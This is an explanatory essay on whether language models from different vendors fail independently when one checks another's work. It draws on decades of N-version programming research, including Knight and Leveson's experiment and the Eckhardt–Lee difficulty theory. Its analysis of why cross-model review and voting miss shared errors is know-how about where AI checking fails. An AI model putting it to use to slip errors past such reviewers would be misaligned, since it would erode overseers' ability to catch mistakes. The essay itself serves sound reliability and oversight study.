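# Correlated errors among language models from different vendors

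## What a check by a second vendor's model assumes

Two language models have correlated errors when one is more likely to be wrong on the questions that the other gets wrong. This matters to anyone who uses one model to check another. Some software companies now pick the checking model from a different vendor (a company that develops a model or sells an agent built on one), hoping it will fail on different things. Software engineers have argued over a similar hope since the 1970s, when they began to run separately written programs side by side.

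Suppose a logistics firm wants to know how much its carriers overcharged it in a year. It sends the invoices to a remote agent, an AI system that another company runs on its own servers, and gets back a figure and a two-page report. If the two sides use Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for delegating tasks that Google published in April 2025, the firm sees little else. According to Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, the client receives a card describing the agent, a task identifier, the states the task passes through, and an "artifact", which is whatever the task produced. The client does not get the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Google called this "opaque execution" and made it a guiding principle of an early version of the protocol.

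The firm can't audit the reasoning, so it runs a cross-vendor check on the result. It can have a second vendor's model redo the task from the same invoices, then compare the two figures itself, or it can ask that model to review the finished report.

Microsoft offers both kinds in Researcher, the Copilot agent that writes research reports. In Critique mode, OpenAI's GPT drafts a report and Anthropic's Claude reviews it. Model Council runs the same question through GPT and Claude at once and adds a summary of where the two reports agree and differ. Microsoft introduced both at the end of March 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026).

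GitHub's command-line coding agent has a GPT model criticise a Claude model's plans and code, and GitHub (2026) has since added the reverse pairing. Its reason is that a model reviewing its own work has "the same training data and techniques, the same blind spots". In GitHub's own test on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of hard coding problems, adding a GPT-5.4 reviewer to Claude Sonnet 4.6 closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. GitHub measured this gain against Sonnet working alone, so the figure doesn't show how much of it came from the change of vendor. Some of it may have come from having any second review, or from the reviewer being a capable model.

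Both of these products also run on models that other companies developed. A firm that buys work from one agent vendor and has a second vendor's agent check it may therefore be using the same underlying model for both, and under A2A it cannot see which model the other agent uses.

### What it means to fail independently

Suppose the remote agent and the checking model each err on 10% of tasks. If their failures are independent, knowing that one failed on a task does not change the chance that the other failed on it. The chance that both fail is then the product of their separate chances, as *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) sets out for pairs of programs. Here that is 10% of 10%, or 1%. If the two models instead err on exactly the same tasks, both are wrong on 10% of them and the second model adds nothing.

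Most real pairs presumably fall somewhere between. Here are four possible pairs, with 1,000 tasks each and every model wrong on 100 of them.

| How the errors overlap | Both right | Exactly one wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 800 | 200 | 0 |
| As independent failures would | 810 | 180 | 10 |
| Half of each model's errors coincide | 850 | 100 | 50 |
| Completely | 900 | 0 | 100 |

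Every model in the table is 90% accurate, so a buyer who knows only the two accuracy scores can't work out the last column, which is the one that matters for the check. Bishop describes it with a "dependency factor", the actual rate at which two programs fail together divided by the rate that independence predicts. The factor is 0, 1, 5 and 10 for the four rows.

The table also separates two assumptions, as Bishop does. The weaker one is that separately developed systems have different faults, so their failures do not overlap completely. If that holds, a second system is worth something. The "much stronger" assumption, as Bishop calls it, is that the failures are statistically independent, and only this one justifies multiplying 10% by 10%. GitHub describes its second model as an "independent reviewer", which is accurate in the sense that another company trained it, but only measurement can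 show whether it also fails independently.

A coincident failure occurs when two or more systems fail on the same input, whether or not their outputs match. A shared wrong answer is a coincident failure in which two systems give the same incorrect answer to the same question. Suppose the carriers overcharged the logistics firm by $41,200. The agent leaves out the fuel surcharges and reports $38,500, while the second model counts some invoices twice and reports $52,000. Both have failed, but the figures differ, so the firm knows that something is wrong. If both models leave out the fuel surcharges, both report $38,500, and the firm becomes more confident in a wrong number than it was before the check.

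When the second model redoes the work, the dangerous cases are those where both models give the same wrong answer, and the last column of the table gives an upper bound on these. When the second model reviews the work instead, it produces only a list of objections, with no second figure to compare, so an error escapes if the reviewer doesn't object to it. A reviewer that would have left out the surcharges itself is unlikely to notice that they are missing, though spotting a mistake and avoiding it are different skills, and a model may have one without the other.

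### Why agreement is a poor guide

How often two models agree is a poor measure of how correlated their errors are, because accurate models agree mostly by both being right. For example, suppose two models answer multiple-choice questions with four options, fail independently, and spread their errors evenly over the three wrong options. If each model is right half the time, they pick the same option on about 33% of questions. If each is right 95% of the time, they pick the same option on about 90%. The second pair agrees nearly three times as often, although neither pair's errors are correlated.

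Two good models should thus agree often whether or not their errors are independent. To test for independence, a researcher can take the questions that at least one model gets wrong, count how often both fail or give the same wrong answer, and compare that count with a chance baseline, the number expected if the models failed independently. This requires an answer key, which the buyer in the invoice case doesn't have. It also requires many questions, because accurate models make few errors. Two independent models that are each 95% accurate fail together on about 25 questions in 10,000.

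Language models from different companies can share errors because the companies use much of the same public text and broadly similar training methods. A company first trains a model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the public web (pretraining). It then trains the model further on example answers, ratings and tasks with checkable results, so that it follows instructions and solves problems (post-training). As a result, models from all of these companies can learn the same false claim from the many websites that repeat it, or the same habit from raters who tend to reward it.

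GitHub's argument about blind spots therefore also applies to models from different vendors. If common training data is why a model misses its own mistakes, then models from two vendors should miss the same mistakes to the extent that their training data overlaps. The argument supports expecting some benefit from changing vendors, but it doesn't support assuming that the two models' errors are independent.

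### N-version programming

Software engineers came to this problem from hardware, where triple modular redundancy is a standard way to make a machine reliable. Three copies of a component receive the same input, and a voter passes on whatever output at least two of them produce. This works for physical parts because they wear out or break at different times. A program's faults, however, are mistakes in its design, and every copy contains the same ones. When one copy returns a wrong output, the other two return the same output and the voter passes it on.

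N-version programming replaces the copies with programs written by different people. Bishop credits the idea to a 1977 conference paper by Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen, and Chen and Avizienis published a fuller account in 1978. As Knight and Leveson describe the procedure in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, several people or teams separately write a program from the same specification. The programs, called versions, run in parallel on the same inputs. A voter collects their outputs, and the system treats the majority output as correct.

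If N versions of a program fail independently, Knight and Leveson explain, the failure probability of the whole system is approximately proportional to the Nth power of the failure probability of one version. Three versions that each fail on one input in a thousand would all fail together on one in a billion. A vote among the three can go wrong when two of them fail, which would happen on about three inputs in a million, still more than three hundred times less often than a single version fails. Ordinary testing does not achieve an improvement of that size at a comparable price, but the improvement depends entirely on the versions failing independently.

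Even hardware engineers could not assume that components fail independently. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration mode damaged all three parts of a triply redundant system. They also point out that redundancy does not help if the components are poor to begin with. If three components each fail 60% of the time, independently, then at least two of them fail about 65% of the time, so a majority vote is slightly less reliable than a single component.

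Aircraft makers used the idea anyway. On the Airbus A310, two programs on different microprocessors control the slats and flaps, the movable surfaces on the front and rear edges of the wing that give extra lift at low speed. The system compares their outputs continuously and disconnects after a fixed delay if the difference exceeds a set threshold. With two programs there is no majority, so the comparison can't show which one is wrong. Knight and Leveson explain that this is good enough on the A310 because the crew only has to know that a failure has occurred to use backup procedures, which allow the aircraft to fly on and land safely. Swedish State Railways did the same with signals around Gothenburg, where a disagreement between two programs turns the lights red.

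It is easier to stop safely than to carry on correctly. Bishop calculates that if each program has a 90% chance of being fault-free, there is a 97% chance that at least two of three are fault-free and a 99% chance that at least one of two is. A pair that shuts down on any disagreement needs only one fault-free program. The buyer of an agent's work is usually in the same position as the pair, and so needs a safe way to handle disagreements, such as having a person look into them. That person would be busy, since exactly one model is wrong on 180 of 1,000 tasks in the independent row of the table above. Comparing outputs does not reveal an error when both systems make the same mistake.

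The work that agents return is also harder to compare. Flap commands are numbers, so a threshold can allow for small differences. Bishop describes how the method has trouble when an input has more than one correct output. At a railway junction, for example, it can be equally safe to hold either train while the other passes, so two correct programs may disagree. Two research reports can differ in nearly every sentence and both be right, or contain the same mistake in different words. Someone has to judge whether they agree, and in Microsoft's Model Council the software also writes the summary of where the reports agree.

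### Accepting an output because two programs agree

Engineers soon began using paired programs for testing as well. Testers ordinarily have to work out the correct output for every test case, which is slow and expensive for complex software. With two separately written programs, they can run huge numbers of cases, look only at those where the outputs differ, and take the rest as correct. Bishop calls this back-to-back testing. Knight and Leveson report that some supporters of using multiple versions argued that each version could be less reliable than a lone program would have to be, since voting would make up the difference. They also describe a proposal to buy the software by mail order from hobbyist programmers.

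Bishop reports on a rerun of the Project on Diverse Software, in which teams in England, Norway and Finland had each written a protection system for a nuclear reactor. Back-to-back testing exposed 31 of the 33 distinct faults. In two other experiments it exposed only 18 of 27 and 123 of 270, though it matched the alternative methods in both. Bishop suspects that procedure explains part of the gap. In the reactor project, researchers examined all three programs whenever there was a discrepancy. The other two experiments counted a fault as found only if a majority vote went against the faulty program, so a fault could be missed when the one correct program was outvoted. For someone comparing the work of two models, this is an argument for investigating disagreements rather than simply siding with the majority or the stronger model.

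Back-to-back testing can't show that outputs are correct when the programs agree. The tester accepts those outputs on the assumption that two programs are unlikely to contain the same fault, but the test can't check this assumption, because a shared fault causes no discrepancy. Some early research relied on the same assumption. Knight and Leveson found two experiments on N-version programming whose designers had counted an output as correct whenever both versions produced it, so common errors could have gone unnoticed. Other experiments had found common faults, but their designs did not allow a statistical conclusion about independence. For their own experiment, published in 1986, Knight and Leveson scored every version against a separate trusted program, so that agreement among the versions would not count as proof that they were right.

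## Knight and Leveson's test of independently written programs

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine assigned the same programming task to advanced computer science classes at both universities. Nine students in Virginia and eighteen at Irvine each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The task came from an aerospace company. The program reads up to 100 two-dimensional points representing radar echoes and determines whether to launch an interceptor at the object that caused them. It tests fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the results using settings that vary between inputs.

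A team at the Research Triangle Institute had already used this problem and had found ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification before giving it to the students. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other and answered questions only by email. If a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, they sent the answer to everyone. The students could use any reference book, since programmers at separate companies might also consult the same books.

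Each student got fifteen sample inputs with the correct outputs for debugging. The finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Knight and Leveson generated a different 200 for each program, because a common test would have removed the same faults from every program. A program that fails on 1% of inputs would still pass a test of this size about one time in seven.

Between May and September 1984, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on one million further random inputs. Each input stood for an unusual event on the radar. If such an event occurs every ten minutes, a million would represent about twenty years of use. For each input, a version had to produce the launch decision and 240 intermediate results, all true or false. It failed if any of these 241 results differed from the reference program's, or if it crashed. The Research Triangle Institute had already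 run the reference program on several million test cases. Its researchers had found that harmless rounding differences could look like failures, so Knight and Leveson gave every student the same function for comparing numbers to a limited precision.

### How often the versions failed together

The programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 gave entirely correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst, version 22, failed on 9,656 of the million inputs, just under 1%. On average, a version failed on about 700.

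Two or more of the 27 versions failed on the same input 1,255 times. Exactly two versions failed on 551 of these inputs, three on 343, and four on 242. Eight versions failed together on two inputs.

When Knight and Leveson first examined the faults that several versions had in common, every one involved programs from both universities, so the coincidences were not confined to students who had shared the same teachers. Their table of coincident failures between the two groups shows that version 20, from Irvine, failed on all 323 inputs on which version 8, from Virginia, failed. All 71 failures of version 7, also from Virginia, coincided with failures of two different Irvine programs.

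Other pairs look close to independent. Version 22 from Irvine and version 6 from Virginia failed together on 15 inputs, compared with about 11 expected from their separate failure rates. A single correlation figure for all 27 programs would therefore be a poor guide to any particular pair.

### The test of independence

To test whether 1,255 was more than chance would produce, Knight and Leveson worked out how often two or more versions should fail together if they failed independently. Call the failure rates of the 27 versions p₁, p₂ and so on up to p₂₇. With independent failures, the probability that no version fails on a given input is the product of their separate chances of success:

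P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − p₂₇)

The probability that exactly one version fails is a sum of 27 terms, one for each version that might be the one to fail. Each term takes P₀, removes that version's chance of success and puts in its chance of failure:

P₁ = P₀p₁/(1 − p₁) + P₀p₂/(1 − p₂) + ⋯ + P₀p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)

Whatever remains is the probability that two or more fail:

P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁

The failure rates from the experiment give a P_more of about 0.000127, or 127 inputs in a million.

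| Versions failing on the same input | Inputs expected if independent | Inputs observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 981,165 | 983,539 |
| One | 18,708 | 15,206 |
| Two | 126 | 551 |
| Three or more | fewer than 1 | 704 |

The last row differs most from the result expected under independence. If these programs failed independently, three or more would fail together on about one in two million inputs.

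Some excess over 127 could be luck, so Knight and Leveson calculated a z statistic, which expresses the excess in standard deviations. If K is the number of inputs on which two or more versions failed and n is the number of inputs,

z = (K − nP_more) / √(nP_more(1 − P_more))

The numerator of this fraction is about 1,128 and the denominator is about 11. Knight and Leveson give z as 100.51. If the versions failed independently, z would exceed 2.33 only 1% of the time, so they rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. They could also have rejected it at a far stricter level.

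A z of 100 is overwhelming evidence of dependence, but it doesn't measure how strong the dependence is. With the same failure rates and only 10,000 inputs, z would have been about 10. Bishop's dependency factor is a better measure of strength. For two versions picked at random from the 27, the published counts give an average of 13 coincident failures per million inputs, where independence predicts 0.36, so the factor is about 36.

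A second program could still have been very useful. When one of these versions failed, a second version picked at random also failed about 1.8% of the time, so comparing the two would have exposed roughly 98% of the failures. If failures had been independent, the comparison would have exposed more than 99.9%, so engineers who relied on the independence formula would have badly underestimated how often errors slip through. An unlucky choice of programs could also have made the comparison much less useful. For example, version 20 failed every time version 8 did.

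Knight and Leveson wrote that their result applied to this one problem and might or might not extend to others. They concluded that a system built by N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence formula predicts, not that the method doesn't work. They added that one could still reach the required reliability by using more versions.

### The mistakes behind the shared failures

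Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, and on a first analysis about half of these involved two or more programs. Faults confined to one program tended to be slips. For example, one student typed the wrong index in a list of coordinates, which caused 1,297 failures. The shared faults were generally harder to spot.

One of the shared faults concerned three points on a straight line. The third launch condition is met when three consecutive points form an angle, measured at the second point, that differs from 180 degrees by more than some margin. If the second point lies between the other two, the angle is 180 degrees and the condition is not met. If the path through the points doubles back at the second point, they are still in line, but the angle is zero and the condition is met. Several students forgot the second case.

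The students' programs made the mistake in different ways. *Detecting Common Mode Failures in N-Version Software Using Weakest Precondition Analysis* (Yoon, Cha and colleagues, 1997) reprints the code. Version 3 measured the three distances between the points and set the angle to 180 degrees whenever two of them added up to the third. Version 8 compared the slopes of two lines and set the angle to 180 degrees whenever they were equal. Version 20 had a similar fault. Version 25 missed only the doubled-back tracks where the first point lay between the other two and closer to the second. Writing different algorithms did not protect the students from the mistake, because their understanding of the geometry was incomplete.

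Programs that contain the same mistake do not always fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding can change the result in borderline cases. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times.

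Programs can also fail on the same input because of different mistakes. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced each version's failures to the underlying faults. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which suggested that parts of the problem were harder than others. Other errors seemed unrelated, yet the programs containing them still failed together more often than expected by chance. They propose that some inputs are special cases that cause difficulty in several parts of the solution.

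Version 20 is another example. Besides omitting the zero-angle case, it contains a formula in which rounding can produce the square root of a negative number when three points are exactly or nearly in line and the angle is zero. This mistake is different from the one in version 8, but a track that doubles back can trigger either. Yoon and colleagues report that the analysis covered 945 pairs of faults in different programs, 93 of which caused common failures. Another 67 looked as if they might, but there were too few failures to be sure.

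Random tests easily miss special cases of this kind. Knight and his colleague Paul Ammann mapped some of the failing inputs by varying two coordinates while holding everything else fixed. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) describes the results as solid regions in which every input they tried made the program fail. They needed test points 0.2 apart to see one region and a millionth apart to see another.

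Knight and Leveson suggested two reasons why so many of the remaining faults were shared. Some parts of a problem may be difficult for everybody, an idea that also underlies a 1985 probability theory of coincident failure. Compilers and testing may also remove the random slips first, leaving the misconceptions. In the second case, better testing could make each program more reliable while raising the proportion of its remaining failures that other programs share.

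### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph did not accept the result and published a series of criticisms. They argued mainly that a more rigorous development process would have led to fewer shared faults. Knight and Leveson answered them in 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

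Avizienis objected to the use of "classroom programmers". Knight and Leveson replied that all the university experiments had used students, including his own, where the students worked in pairs and received a salary for a summer. They also doubted that professionals would share fewer failures, since students might be expected to make more random errors. One of their participants had more than ten years of professional experience in scientific programming, and that person's program had faults whose failures correlated with those of a student with no professional experience. That is only one case, and an experiment with 27 professionals might have come out differently.

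The critics also called Knight and Leveson's method careless. The experiment had not required any particular way of developing software, Avizienis called the process "casual", and Joseph thought 200 acceptance tests far too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs before submitting them, and that the acceptance test was only meant to ensure that every version was fit for the experiment. The average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, a lower rate than in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also cited a study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson, in which extensive testing of eight versions was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. A person who designs tests may well overlook the same special case as the person who wrote the program.

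UCLA's most recent experiment seemed to contradict Knight and Leveson's result. Six teams had written a flight-control program in six languages. The researchers removed 82 faults before acceptance, including only one identical pair, and found one more identical pair among the eleven faults discovered later. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can cause coincident failures. They found no evidence that anyone had tested the UCLA programs for independence. They also thought those programs were much less diverse than they looked. The specification was 64 pages long, compared with six for the missile problem, and it prescribed the algorithms and many of the intermediate values.

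There was less disagreement about the narrowness of the problem. Knight and Leveson had themselves said that their conclusion was conditional on one application. But they disputed that UCLA's application differed in scale, since both programs had roughly a thousand lines or fewer and software engineers consider 50,000 lines medium-sized.

Joseph's objection to the scoring matters more for anyone who compares two systems' answers. Knight and Leveson counted a voting system as failed whenever most of its versions failed, even if their outputs differed. Joseph argued that such a system gives a wrong result only if the wrong outputs are similar. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that returns nothing when it should return something has also failed, and that otherwise any program could be made reliable by having it abort every time. That standard is fair for a missile system, but a buyer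 who can investigate disagreements is much better off with two different wrong answers than with two identical ones. The distinction seems to have made little difference in this experiment. When researchers voted again on each of the 241 results separately, the outcome was the same, which suggests that the versions were mostly wrong about the same results, and two wrong values for a true-or-false result are always identical.

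A later criticism concerned the reference program. ORA, a company that worked on proving programs correct, examined another program written for the same missile problem. ORA's *Verifying Launch Interceptor Routines With the Asymptotic Method* (1994) explains that a tiny rounding difference can flip a true-or-false test on a borderline input. If the reference program uses one valid formula and several students use another, all of those students' programs will disagree with it on the same borderline inputs. The experiment will then record coincident failures even though none of the programs is at fault. ORA was not convinced that comparing cosines was a mistake, because a program normally has to compute the cosine first to find the angle.

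This may have inflated the count of 1,255, but it probably doesn't account for most of that count. Version 8 had only two faults, and in both it treated a zero angle as 180 degrees, which rounding cannot explain. Versions 8 and 20 failed together on 323 inputs, more than twice the 127 joint failures expected across all 27 versions if failures were independent.

Avizienis questioned the word "experiment" because he took it to imply that others could repeat the procedure. Knight and Leveson answered that they had published the procedure and the specification. Researchers repeated the experiment in June 2026 with programs written by language models, according to Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026).

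### Later experiments with human programmers

NASA sponsored a larger experiment in 1985. Twenty pairs of graduate students at four universities each wrote a program for a navigation instrument. The instrument estimates an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors and must keep working when some of them fail. The programs went through more than a thousand tests and then ran on 920,746 further inputs. Seven of the twenty passed everything. On some inputs, between two and eight of the others failed together.

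Knight and Leveson report that a group led by David Eckhardt of NASA, which included Kelly, tested these programs and rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, a single NASA version failed on about 0.6% of inputs, while three versions with a vote failed on about 0.02%, a thirtyfold improvement. Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, studied twenty programs for the same instrument and found, like Brilliant and colleagues, that both related and unrelated mistakes caused coincident failures.

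Some evidence also supported the critics. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, which appears to analyse the same twenty programs, reports 61 distinct faults, fewer than 12% of which showed any positive correlation. Most of the similar faults were trivial, and proper testing would easily have found them. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification.

Seventeen years after the NASA project, 34 teams of four undergraduates in Hong Kong wrote programs for the same instrument, this time in C and from a corrected specification. Cai, Lyu and Vouk published the results in 2005 in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. They had a stake in the earlier argument, since Lyu was one of the critics. After about 1,200 acceptance tests, they ran the programs on 100,000 random inputs. Thirty programs never failed, and the other four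 failed 2, 618, 1,351 and 2,760 times. There were only 57 coincident failures, none involving more than two versions.

Knight and Leveson's test would not reject independence on these numbers. If the four programs failed independently, their failure rates would imply about 62 coincident failures, slightly more than the 57 that occurred. But the pairs differed greatly. Versions 22 and 34 failed together on 25 inputs, compared with about 8 expected under independence. Versions 22 and 29 never failed together, compared with 17 expected, apparently because their faults showed up under different patterns of sensor failure. With so few failing programs, the close match between 57 and 62 may well be a coincidence.

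Different Hong Kong teams did make the same mistakes before their programs were accepted. Thirteen of the 34 programs had the same fault in setting a display mode, and seven had the same initialisation fault. Five types of fault appeared in both the Hong Kong and NASA projects. For example, four teams in Hong Kong and eleven in the NASA project forgot to cut the sensor readings to 12 bits. The programmers in the two projects had trained in different countries and decades, and had used different programming languages.

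The acceptance test seems to have made the difference. In Hong Kong every program was tested on the same set of about 1,200 cases, which removed the common faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson had avoided this filtering by giving each program its own 200 inputs. The critics were right that thorough testing can remove many shared faults, but it does so only if somebody has worked out the correct outputs and the test cases happen to include the inputs that everyone finds hard.

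Cai and colleagues overstate how much voting among three versions improved reliability. They claim it made the system between 900 and 20,000 times more reliable than a single version, and a simpler calculation in the same paper gives about 15,000. The simpler calculation divides the 57 coincident failures by the 5,984 possible groups of three, as though each coincident failure affected only one group. But two versions that fail together outvote any third version, and each pair belongs to 32 groups. Correcting for this gives an improvement of about 450 times, which is still very large.

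### Several versions or one good one

Les Hatton, a software researcher, has argued that several versions can still beat one good version, even if their failures are not independent. The 1986 data support part of this argument. The published counts imply that if three of the 27 programs are picked at random and vote, two or more of them fail on about 37 inputs per million, which Knight and Leveson round to 0.00004 in their reply. The average single version fails on about 700 inputs per million. Voting therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of about 19, compared with a factor of more than 600 if the failures had been independent.

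Still, eight of the 27 programs failed less often than the average group of three did when voting. A buyer who could have identified one of those eight would have done better to use it alone, but identifying one would have been hard. All 27 had passed an acceptance test, and the students' own estimates of reliability were of little help. These ranged from 75% to 100%, and most of the programs were more reliable than the students thought. Voting among three versions partly protects a buyer who can't tell a good program from a bad one.

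It is fairer to compare three versions with one program developed on the same total budget. Knight and Leveson note that money spent on extra versions could instead pay for more sophisticated testing or formal verification. They add that, of the university experiments, only Shimeall and Leveson's had compared N-version programming with the alternatives.

How much independence matters depends on the reliability required. US aviation rules allow a critical failure only if it is "extremely improbable", which in practice means at most one failure per billion flight hours. Engineers cannot demonstrate a rate that low by testing alone, so claims that several versions together had reached it relied heavily on the independence formula. This was the use of N-version programming that Knight and Leveson most wanted to stop.

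## Why separate development does not make failures independent

Knight and Leveson's students worked separately, yet two or more of their programs failed together about ten times as often as would be expected if their failures were independent. A year before that result was published, the NASA researchers Eckhardt and Lee gave a reason to expect it in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They explain the idea with two coins. Before each round, somebody picks one of two conditions at random. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under the first condition and a 60% chance under the second.

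Suppose two coins are tossed in each round under one of two equally likely conditions. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under the first condition and 60% of the time under the second. Over many rounds each coin lands tails half the time, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails in 25% of rounds. In fact both land tails in 26% of rounds, the average of 16% and 36%. Neither coin affects the other, but when one lands tails, the second condition is more likely to be in force, so the other coin is more likely to land tails too. In software, the programs correspond to the coins, the inputs to the conditions, and failures to tails.

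### The difficulty function

Eckhardt and Lee imagine the population of all programs that people might write from a given specification, and treat writing a version as drawing one program at random from it. For each input x, θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on x. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, call θ the difficulty function.

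Inputs are random too. A single version fails with probability E[θ], where E is the average over inputs, weighted by how often each occurs in use.

Now suppose two teams work in complete isolation, so that the two draws do not influence each other. On any particular input x, both versions fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). To get the overall rate of coincident failure, one averages this over all inputs:

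P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the rate of coincident failure expected if failures were independent. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Any variation in difficulty therefore raises the rate of coincident failure above the independent rate, even though the teams never communicated.

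For example, suppose that 90% of tasks are easy, with a failure probability of 0.01, and 10% are hard, with a failure probability of 0.5. A version's average failure rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.059² = 0.0035 of tasks. The true rate is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.0251, about seven times higher.

Each of these versions fails on 5.9% of tasks overall, but when one has failed on a task, the other fails on it 43% of the time (0.0251 divided by 0.059). This is because the first failure raises the chance that the task is hard from 10% to 85%, and half of all versions fail on a hard task.

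Independent failures can be common. If every task had a difficulty of 0.5, two versions would fail together a quarter of the time, and their failures would still be independent. Very reliable versions can also have strongly dependent failures. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, versions never fail on 99% of inputs and often fail on a few of the rest. A version fails on 0.58% of inputs and a pair fails together on 0.37%, about 110 times the rate expected if failures were independent.

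Improving the versions can raise the dependency factor. Suppose better testing removes every failure on the easy tasks in the worked example. Each version's failure rate falls from 5.9% to 5%, but the rate of coincident failure only falls from 2.51% to 2.5%, so the dependency factor rises from about 7 to 10. Knight and Leveson suspected that something like this had happened to their programs. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends the theory to this trade-off between reliability and diversity. A high dependency factor may therefore simply mean that the developers have fixed the easy mistakes.

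### What happens with more versions

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how much a majority vote helps. They had no data on real difficulty functions, so they used plausible hypothetical ones. In one, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. If failures were independent, a vote among five such versions would fail less than a hundred-thousandth as often as a single version. Because difficulty varies, it fails about a hundredth as often. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes seventeen versions, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

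That is still a large improvement, but it depends on most programs being right on each input. If more than half of all programs fail on an input, adding versions makes a majority failure more likely. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, reliability peaks at seven versions and then declines. In the worked example above, half of all versions fail on the hard tasks, so even a vote among an unlimited number of versions would fail on 5% of tasks, compared with 5.9% for a single version.

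The same limit applies to votes among language models. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) assumes that the models' errors are independent once a shared hidden variable is fixed. Difficulty plays the same role in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. The paper's formula implies that if each model is 90% accurate and the scores that determine whether the models err have a correlation of 0.5, the vote's error rate never falls below about 3.5%, however many models take part.

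### Why secrecy doesn't help

In the 1970s and 1980s, "independent development" mostly meant that the teams did not talk to each other. Littlewood and colleagues point out that people at the time assumed, without much argument, that the versions would fail independently. Keeping two teams apart stops one from picking up the other's mistakes, but it does not change which inputs each team finds hard. If both teams find the same inputs hard, their versions will tend to fail together.

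Real teams are not completely isolated. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, note that developers often have a similar education, use the same reference books and receive the same corrections to the specification. A shared correction may lead all the teams to see the problem the same way, but it also removes an error that they might all have built into their programs. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 partly because isolating the teams would have restricted communication between software and system engineers.

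Difficulty can also come from the structure of the task rather than from how people think. Bishop found an example in the nuclear reactor programs, where one output was true if any of several conditions was true. A program that got one condition wrong still gave the right output whenever another condition was true, so its mistake was visible only when all the others were false. If another program had an unrelated mistake in a different condition, that mistake would tend to show up on the same inputs.

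Bishop calls this error masking. In this case the dependency factor is about 1/P₀, where P₀ is the share of inputs on which the correct output is false. If the correct output is false on one input in ten, two programs with unrelated mistakes fail together about ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent, however rare the mistakes are. The missile problem that Knight and Leveson used contains many conditions combined in this way. Bishop reports that masking could produce dependency factors of one or two orders of magnitude on this problem, and the average factor of about 36 in their data falls in that range. Their problem may therefore be an unusually bad case, and it would be a mistake to apply the factor of 36 to other work.

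### Two methods with different difficulties

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both versions come from the same population of programs. A project manager can instead make the teams work differently, for example by assigning different programming languages or test procedures. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to cover this. Each method of development makes some programs more likely and others less, so it has its own difficulty function. For a version from method A and a version from method B, developed separately,

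P(both fail) = E[θA θB] = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term is the covariance of the two difficulty functions. It is positive if inputs that are hard under one method tend to be hard under the other, negative if they tend to be easy under the other, and zero if there is neither tendency. When the covariance is negative, the two versions fail together less often than independent ones would, which is impossible in Eckhardt and Lee's version of the theory.

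If 10% of tasks in the worked example are still hard for each method, but no task is hard for both, then 80% of tasks are easy for both methods. On the remaining 20%, one version has a failure probability of 0.5 and the other of 0.01. Each version's overall failure rate is unchanged, but the joint rate is 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0011, less than a third of the independent rate of 0.0035.

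The hard tasks can also overlap in part:

| Share of A's hard tasks that are also hard for B | Both fail, per 10,000 tasks | Chance that B fails when A has failed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 251 | 43% |
| Half | 131 | 22% |
| One in ten | 35 | 6% |
| None | 11 | 2% |

The third row gives the overlap expected if failures were independent, which is one in ten because 10% of all tasks are hard for B. Separate development does not make that overlap more likely than any other.

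Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two sets of real programs. It was positive in Knight and Leveson's data and negative in an experiment where researchers had planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues describe that experiment as rather contrived. Bishop found both positive and negative correlations among pairs of faults in the reactor programs. In some pairs, one program's fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other's only a wrong 0, so the two could never fail together because at least one always gave the correct value. Negative correlation is therefore possible, but Littlewood and colleagues saw no way for an engineer to justify assuming it in a real system.

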